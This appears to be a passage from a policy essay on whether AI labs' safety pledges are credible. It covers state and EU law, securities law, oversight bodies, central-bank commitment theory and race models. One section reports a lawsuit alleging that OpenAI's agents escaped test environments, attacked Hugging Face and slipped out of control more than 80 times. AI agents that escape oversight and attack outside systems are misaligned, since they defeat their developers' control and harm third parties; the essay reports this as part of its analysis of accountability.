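New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show that they comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
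|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who decides what the framework promises | The company | The company | The company, within the Code's requirements |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
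| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which is large enough to matter when the company decides whether to delay a release. The Code also lists risks that every signer must assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control, so a lab can't leave them out of its framework.

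No one has been fined under either law so far. New York's law isn't in force yet, and by early December the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

### Consumer protection law

California's first lawsuit against OpenAI over AI safety relies on much older law. In August 2026, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

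The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, an attack involving hundreds of agents lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

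The complaint also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment.

Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws, whether or not he also relies on SB 53. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaches its framework, but under the unfair competition law a court can also order the company to change how it operates. That law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had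 to pay about $302 million on this basis over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Consumer protection law generally applies when a company's claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar rule nationally. In October, Duball noted reports that the commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

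Executives can personally face claims of deceptive trade practices. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed in June names Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI's companies. It mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users but also alleges deceptive trade practices (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*).

Courts usually ignore puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. OpenAI's claim to provide "the most capable and safest AI systems" is probably puffery, but a claim that engineers monitor every test is not, because a court can check whether it was true.

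OpenAI's 20% computing pledge is a borderline case. It was specific enough to test, but it concerned the future, and few people bought ChatGPT because of it. In a 2024 letter to senators, the company said it was continuing to uphold the commitment. That claim is easier to judge because it described the present, so if it was false, the company misstated a fact. But the letter was addressed to senators, so a consumer case would also need customers whom it had misled.

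### What a company must tell investors

Investors have stronger rights than customers, and Anthropic took on new duties to them when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, once the registration statement takes effect, people who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in it without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

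American law normally protects companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so it doesn't cover forecasts in Anthropic's registration statement. Anthropic can still argue, under an older court-made doctrine, that specific warnings kept its forecasts from being misleading.

Federal appeals judges in San Francisco have ruled that a company can also mislead investors with a warning, by saying that something "could" happen when it already has. Anthropic amended its filing twice, changing a warning about faster research into an announcement that it had met its acceleration threshold. The rule encourages corrections like these, though METR was publishing its own findings in the same days.

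Anthropic's announcement is partly an opinion because it is based on what the company "expects" from future models. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would want to know. Anthropic named no models, figures or dates, so an investor might argue that it left out too much. The company would answer that it disclosed the conclusion and that the details would help competitors.

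General statements about values rarely lead to liability. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders, who complained that the company had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court thought such codes describe a company's aspirations. Courts would probably treat much of a typical safety policy the same way, but not a specific claim that a lab had completed a certain test.

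Securities law therefore does more to deter dishonest forecasts than to make companies keep promises. It also protects investors, whose interests may conflict with a safety pledge. If Anthropic kept a pledge by withholding a profitable but dangerous model, its shareholders would lose money. They could complain that the company had hidden that risk, so the law gives Anthropic a reason to disclose its pledges and how they could hurt sales, but no reason to keep them.

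### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to put less in it. Anthropic seems to be a clear example. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might exceed or differ from what regulations require.

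Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework lets Anthropic make ambitious promises in the policy without risking a fine for breaking them. Two months later, it removed the commitment to pause from the policy. If that commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, but breaking it before then could have led to a penalty.

The timing suggests that SB 53 did not cause the removal. Holden Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the bill. He was mainly worried that Anthropic would fall behind its competitors if it paused, and a maximum fine of $1 million would add almost nothing to that worry. The law may have affected which document contained the promise, but there is little sign that it affected whether Anthropic kept making it.

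The law may still partly apply to a policy that a lab calls voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. A court might hold Anthropic only to the document it designated as its framework, which is the more natural reading, but no court has decided. The rule against misleading statements applies to everything a lab says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would be prohibited from lying about following its voluntary policy even if it is free to break that policy.

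The conduct of Meta and xAI supports the objection, but OpenAI's counts against it. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which had no penalties, but refused to sign the EU's Code, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI retained the promise in its Preparedness Framework to halt work on a model at the Critical level, and it tightened its safeguards when Astra seemed to reach that level.

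Anthropic's share offering may also help explain why Amodei's wording was more cautious in his November essay than it had been in September, before the company filed. During an offering, lawyers usually discourage executives from making promises that investors could later quote in court.

If a lab makes its promises more cautious by dropping a pledge it never expected to keep, outsiders lose only a false impression. The greater danger is that it drops one it would have kept under some legal pressure. SB 53 can't prevent this, because the company decides what to promise. The EU limits the problem by imposing the underlying duties on every company that offers a covered model in Europe. Meta could decline to sign the Code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act.

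## Which mechanisms could make a lab's pledge credible

California can punish a lab under SB 53 for ignoring its safety framework, but the lab still chooses what to promise. Economists studied a similar problem in central banks, whose promises no court would enforce. They proposed appointing stricter decision-makers, penalizing bad outcomes, penalizing exceptions to the promised policy, and setting targets that anyone can check. Labs have tried versions of most of these.

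### Handing the decision to someone stricter

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In Barro and Gordon's model, with b = 4 and a = 1, a bank that chooses afresh each period ends up with 4% inflation. If everyone knows that the banker dislikes inflation four times as much as society does, inflation is 1%, and the loss, measured by society's preferences, falls from 8 to 0.5. The banker doesn't have to resist temptation, because they still want low inflation when the time comes to choose.

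The banker shouldn't care only about inflation. Rogoff's full model includes shocks such as a jump in the price of oil. After such a shock, that banker would let unemployment rise sharply to control inflation.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But the economist Adam Posen argued that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation may produce both the independent bank and the low inflation. Similarly, a lab with cautious founders may create a strong oversight body and behave cautiously without the body causing the caution.

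#### Anthropic's Trust

In 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who would eventually elect most of its board. Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme risks rather than ordinary business. The board chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, while a full term as a Federal Reserve governor lasts 14 years.

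Unlike Rogoff's banker, who sets interest rates, the trustees don't run the lab. They elect directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to train and release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a post on the anonymous blog Popular AI (2026), the share prospectus rules out any role for the Trust in daily management or strategy. The Trust does have a narrow veto over some of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

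So far, the Trust has mostly used its power to choose people. In early October 2026 it had three directors on the board and one empty seat, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post by loops (2026). Its directors therefore held only half of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust is not known to have removed a director or stopped a model. Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment, a change on which it had to consult the Trust.

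It is also unclear whether the trustees are stricter than the executives. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke had joined them. He led the Federal Reserve when it gave its 2012 guidance, so he knows the problem of credible promises well. The others come from global health, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The Trust also isn't fully independent of management. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

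From the start, large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without its consent. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thinks the structure is workable because of this "kill switch", since trustees will back off before investors remove them (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). That makes the company safer to invest in, but it also weakens the Trust when a safety decision would cost investors the most. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust under the structure Anthropic proposed in October.

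#### OpenAI's safety committee

In a 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding* with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed to give the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board a more direct power, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's consent.

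The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that nobody had pushed back. Its requests for more data had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this testimony but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The delays may have been short, or managers may have agreed with them. Even so, this is better evidence that an oversight body has affected releases than anything known about Anthropic's Trust.

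The committee's main weakness is capacity. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company. It is also unknown whether OpenAI told them about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name another.

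| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Elects and removes most directors | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Recorded use | Has elected directors | Twice formally requested a delay |
| Who could weaken it | Large enough majorities of shareholders | The nonprofit, after notifying the attorney general |

Formal power may not survive a serious conflict, as OpenAI's nonprofit directors learned in 2023 when nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave over Altman's firing.

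Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and boycotts and lawsuits followed. The next year, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights.

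In both cases the guardians ended up further from their goal. These two failures suggest that guardians need support from people the company can't do without, though they don't show that delegation can't work. Guardians are also more likely to win a dispute over a short delay than one over who should be chief executive.

### Charging for a broken promise

Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) proposed a contract that penalizes the banker for each point of inflation. In Barro and Gordon's model, the banker gains b from each extra point, so a penalty of b per point removes the temptation and the banker chooses zero inflation. Unlike Rogoff's strict banker, this one still responds properly to shocks.

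New Zealand came closest to trying this. A 1989 law let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for failing to meet agreed goals, but when inflation went above the target in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that such contracts only move the problem to the government, because a government tempted by inflation has little reason to punish a banker for delivering it.

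A lab's board would also find it difficult to cut executives' pay for breaking a pledge that the board itself wanted to escape, so an outsider would have to hold the money. The lab could deposit a bond and let an independent judge decide whether any of the bond was forfeited.

The penalty should grow with the size of the breach. Suppose each percentage point of the computing power OpenAI promised to safety would earn $100 million if the company used it for products. A penalty of slightly more than $100 million for each missing point would make keeping the whole pledge cheaper than breaking any part of it. A flat fine of $1 million would not deter the company, because diverting even one point would earn far more than the fine.

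Making a lab pay for harm would give it a reason to be careful, but not necessarily in the way it promised, because it would pay nothing if it broke its pledge and no harm resulted.

Another approach is to reduce what leaders gain by breaking a pledge. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company. Giving that away would reduce their personal profit from a rushed release, but they would still keep a fortune, and money may not be their main reason for wanting to win.

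Penalties also give labs a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, much as Anthropic had done in December. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's new framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI still makes that promise in its Preparedness Framework, but breaking it may not lead to a fine.

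### Putting a price on exceptions

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, combined a strict central banker with an escape clause that lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty is enough to deter the government after a small shock. After a large one, the government would overrule a banker who stayed strict, so the banker adjusts policy just enough to prevent that. The government never uses its power in the model, but the power still affects policy in a crisis.

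Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to give the central bank a public written directive, but no minister has done so. Lohmann's model predicts this, although the reason may just be that ministers and the bank usually agreed.

*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1995) argued that countries could stop exchanging their currency for gold during a war without losing credibility, as long as they returned to the old rate afterwards. Britain stopped in 1797 and resumed at the old rate in 1821, even though this meant a painful fall in prices. Everyone could see when the emergency began and ended, and later governments had a reputation to protect when they wanted to borrow.

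OpenAI's and Anthropic's exceptions for careless rivals are harder to check than an exception for war, because a rival's unreleased model usually isn't public. The lab that wants to use the exception also judges whether the facts justify it.

Attaching conditions to an exception achieves little if a lab can avoid them more easily by amending its policy, as Anthropic did. A lab could close this gap by promising several months' notice before any weakening of the policy takes effect, or by requiring an outsider's consent. OpenAI already has to give California 21 days' notice before its nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or give up control of it. The memorandum contains no such rule for weakening the Preparedness Framework.

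Requiring a lab to announce policy changes in advance would give staff, customers and officials time to respond. It would also make the lab slower to correct a policy that turned out to be dangerous, so the requirement should apply only to changes that weaken protections.

### Targets that outsiders can check

New Zealand adopted an inflation target in 1990, and many other countries followed. Such targets are easy to check because statisticians outside the central bank normally measure inflation and publish it on a fixed schedule. In Britain, the central bank's governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point.

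Being able to check a target doesn't show that it changed anyone's behaviour. *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2005) compared rich countries with and without inflation targets. Inflation fell more in countries that adopted a target, but it had usually been higher there already. After adjusting for this, the paper found no clear benefit from targeting.

Auditors and embedded evaluators could play the statisticians' role at a lab, if they can publish what they find. Computing power is one of the easier things for them to measure, because data centres already record its use. An accountant could have checked OpenAI's 20% pledge if the company had published its total computing power and a rule for which projects counted towards the pledge.

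Dangerous abilities are hard to measure, since a weak result may only mean that the test was poor. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggests asking how difficult it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. A lab can easily publish a safety framework without following it, but it would be much harder to fake a two-week halt to a particular training run if evaluators could read the computer logs.

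### What competition changes

A central bank's promises are easier to check than an AI lab's, because its interest rate is visible every day and bond prices show within minutes whether investors believe it. A lab trains its models in private. It may also lose business or staff by being careful, while a central bank doesn't lose its currency to a rival by keeping its word. Anthropic's share price will react to its pledges once it is listed, but a fall could mean either that investors doubt a pledge or that they believe it and expect it to reduce profits.

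In the first section's condition for a pledge to survive on reputation, g ≤ δv/(1 − δ), a close rival raises g and a race that might soon be over lowers δ. This invented example, in which v is 2 and δ starts at 0.9, shows how the two pressures combine:

| Situation | Gain from breaking the pledge | Value of the trust lost | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 10 | 18 | Yes |
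| A breach also gains 4 over a rival | 14 | 18 | Yes |
| 5% chance each period that the race ends | 10 | 11.8 | Yes |
| Both | 14 | 11.8 | No |

The pledge holds under either pressure alone but not under both. A lab can therefore keep its pledge for years and then break it when a rival gets close and the end seems near, even if its leaders' values haven't changed. Rivalry can also raise v if labs compete for customers or researchers who care about safety.

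### A model of pledges in an AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled how pledges spread among competing developers. In the model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. Safe development costs extra and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development proceeds at a higher speed, s, but may end in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains.

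Two careless developers progress s times as fast as two careful ones, but they lose their gains with probability p, the risk of disaster. If the prize is large, the pair does better by being careful when s(1 − p) is below 1, which for s = 1.5 means a risk above 33%. But carelessness still tends to spread until the risk reaches about 78%, because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they could all commit to safety.

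Before racing, two developers can agree to be safe. The pledge counts only if both make it. There are five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge if the other side also pledges, and punish cheats;
- pledge and keep it on the same terms, but leave punishment to others;
- pledge and cheat;
- refuse to pledge and take risks openly;
- refuse to pledge but be safe anyway.

Punishment slows the cheat down. In one version it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, which produces these results:

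| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads when pledges are possible | What happens if all risk-taking is punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Open risk-taking | Cheap, effective punishment causes too much caution |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Pledging and punishing cheats at lower risks, safety without a pledge at higher ones | Weak punishment leaves much unsafe development |
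| Above 78% | Safe development | Safety without a pledge | Safe development |

Pledges help in the middle range because developers who pledge and punish don't let others exploit them. They take risks too if the other side refuses to pledge, and they slow it down if it pledges and cheats. When punishment also hurts the punisher, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution did the punishing, though a weaker penalty worked less well in the middle range.

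Real labs don't fit the model well. They can't always detect cheating, and they have no obvious lawful way to slow a rival down. The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. By that standard, racing carelessly at a 30% risk of disaster is best, which would be absurd if the disaster could kill people outside the industry. Making a pledge can also reduce a developer's payoff in the model, but Han and colleagues did not show what happens as that reduction grows. That matters for labs because, as Rosenstock notes, signals that take little sacrifice require no real change in behaviour, while those that take a lot may make a company uncompetitive.

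### Pledges that depend on rivals

In Han and colleagues' model, nobody has to be careful alone. A lab could protect itself in the same way by promising to slow down once named rivals have made the same promise and evaluators have confirmed that they are keeping it. The promise requires little of the lab until others join, so even a lab that fears losing its lead can make it.

OpenAI made a different kind of conditional pledge in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The 2025 memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the pledge and explain how it was preparing to carry it out.

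OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and shared its values, so it could always find a reason to keep competing. Anthropic's remaining promise, to delay if all its close rivals contain their risks, has a similar weakness, because one careless or secretive rival would cancel the duty.

A better pledge would have a public trigger and commit each lab to do more as more companies joined. For example, a lab might pledge to delay large training runs by one month if two named rivals did the same, and by three months if four did. Such a pledge would still need reliable evaluators, and probably some protection from antitrust law.

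### Executives' pledges in other industries

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies. They committed to run their companies to benefit customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Like many AI pledges, the statement had no figures, deadlines or penalties.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) asked companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. A chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company was run would normally have asked the board first.

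*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined the corporate documents of more than a hundred companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Most had not changed their governance rules to give more weight to groups other than shareholders, and directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price. When shareholders asked companies to put the statement into practice, the companies generally replied that they already complied. If so, the statement didn't bind them to anything new.

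This evidence is mostly about documents, and a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its rules. But it suggests checking whether a lab's board approved a pledge and whether the pledge changed anyone's budget or pay. Anthropic's board approved its safety policy, so that policy passes the first check, unlike most of the 2019 signatures. OpenAI's computing pledge seems to fail the budget check, if Kahn's sources are right.

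### Employees and recruits

Labs depend on a small number of skilled people, who may care more about a pledge than customers do. Amodei says that recruits push rivals to copy Anthropic's practices, and that customers and the media sometimes do too. He is describing his own company's appeal, but at least one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 went to Anthropic, which supports part of his claim.

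Recruits have the most influence before they accept a job. They can compare what labs are already doing, but they can only guess whether a lab will keep a promise about a future crisis. Once they join, they usually own shares that would lose value if the lab fell behind. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power against a board that had reportedly acted partly over safety.

According to its prospectus, Anthropic plans to issue its employees a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' support to overrule the Trust, employees could protect the Trust by withholding that support. But they would have to be willing to do so even when the Trust's decision was reducing the value of their own shares.
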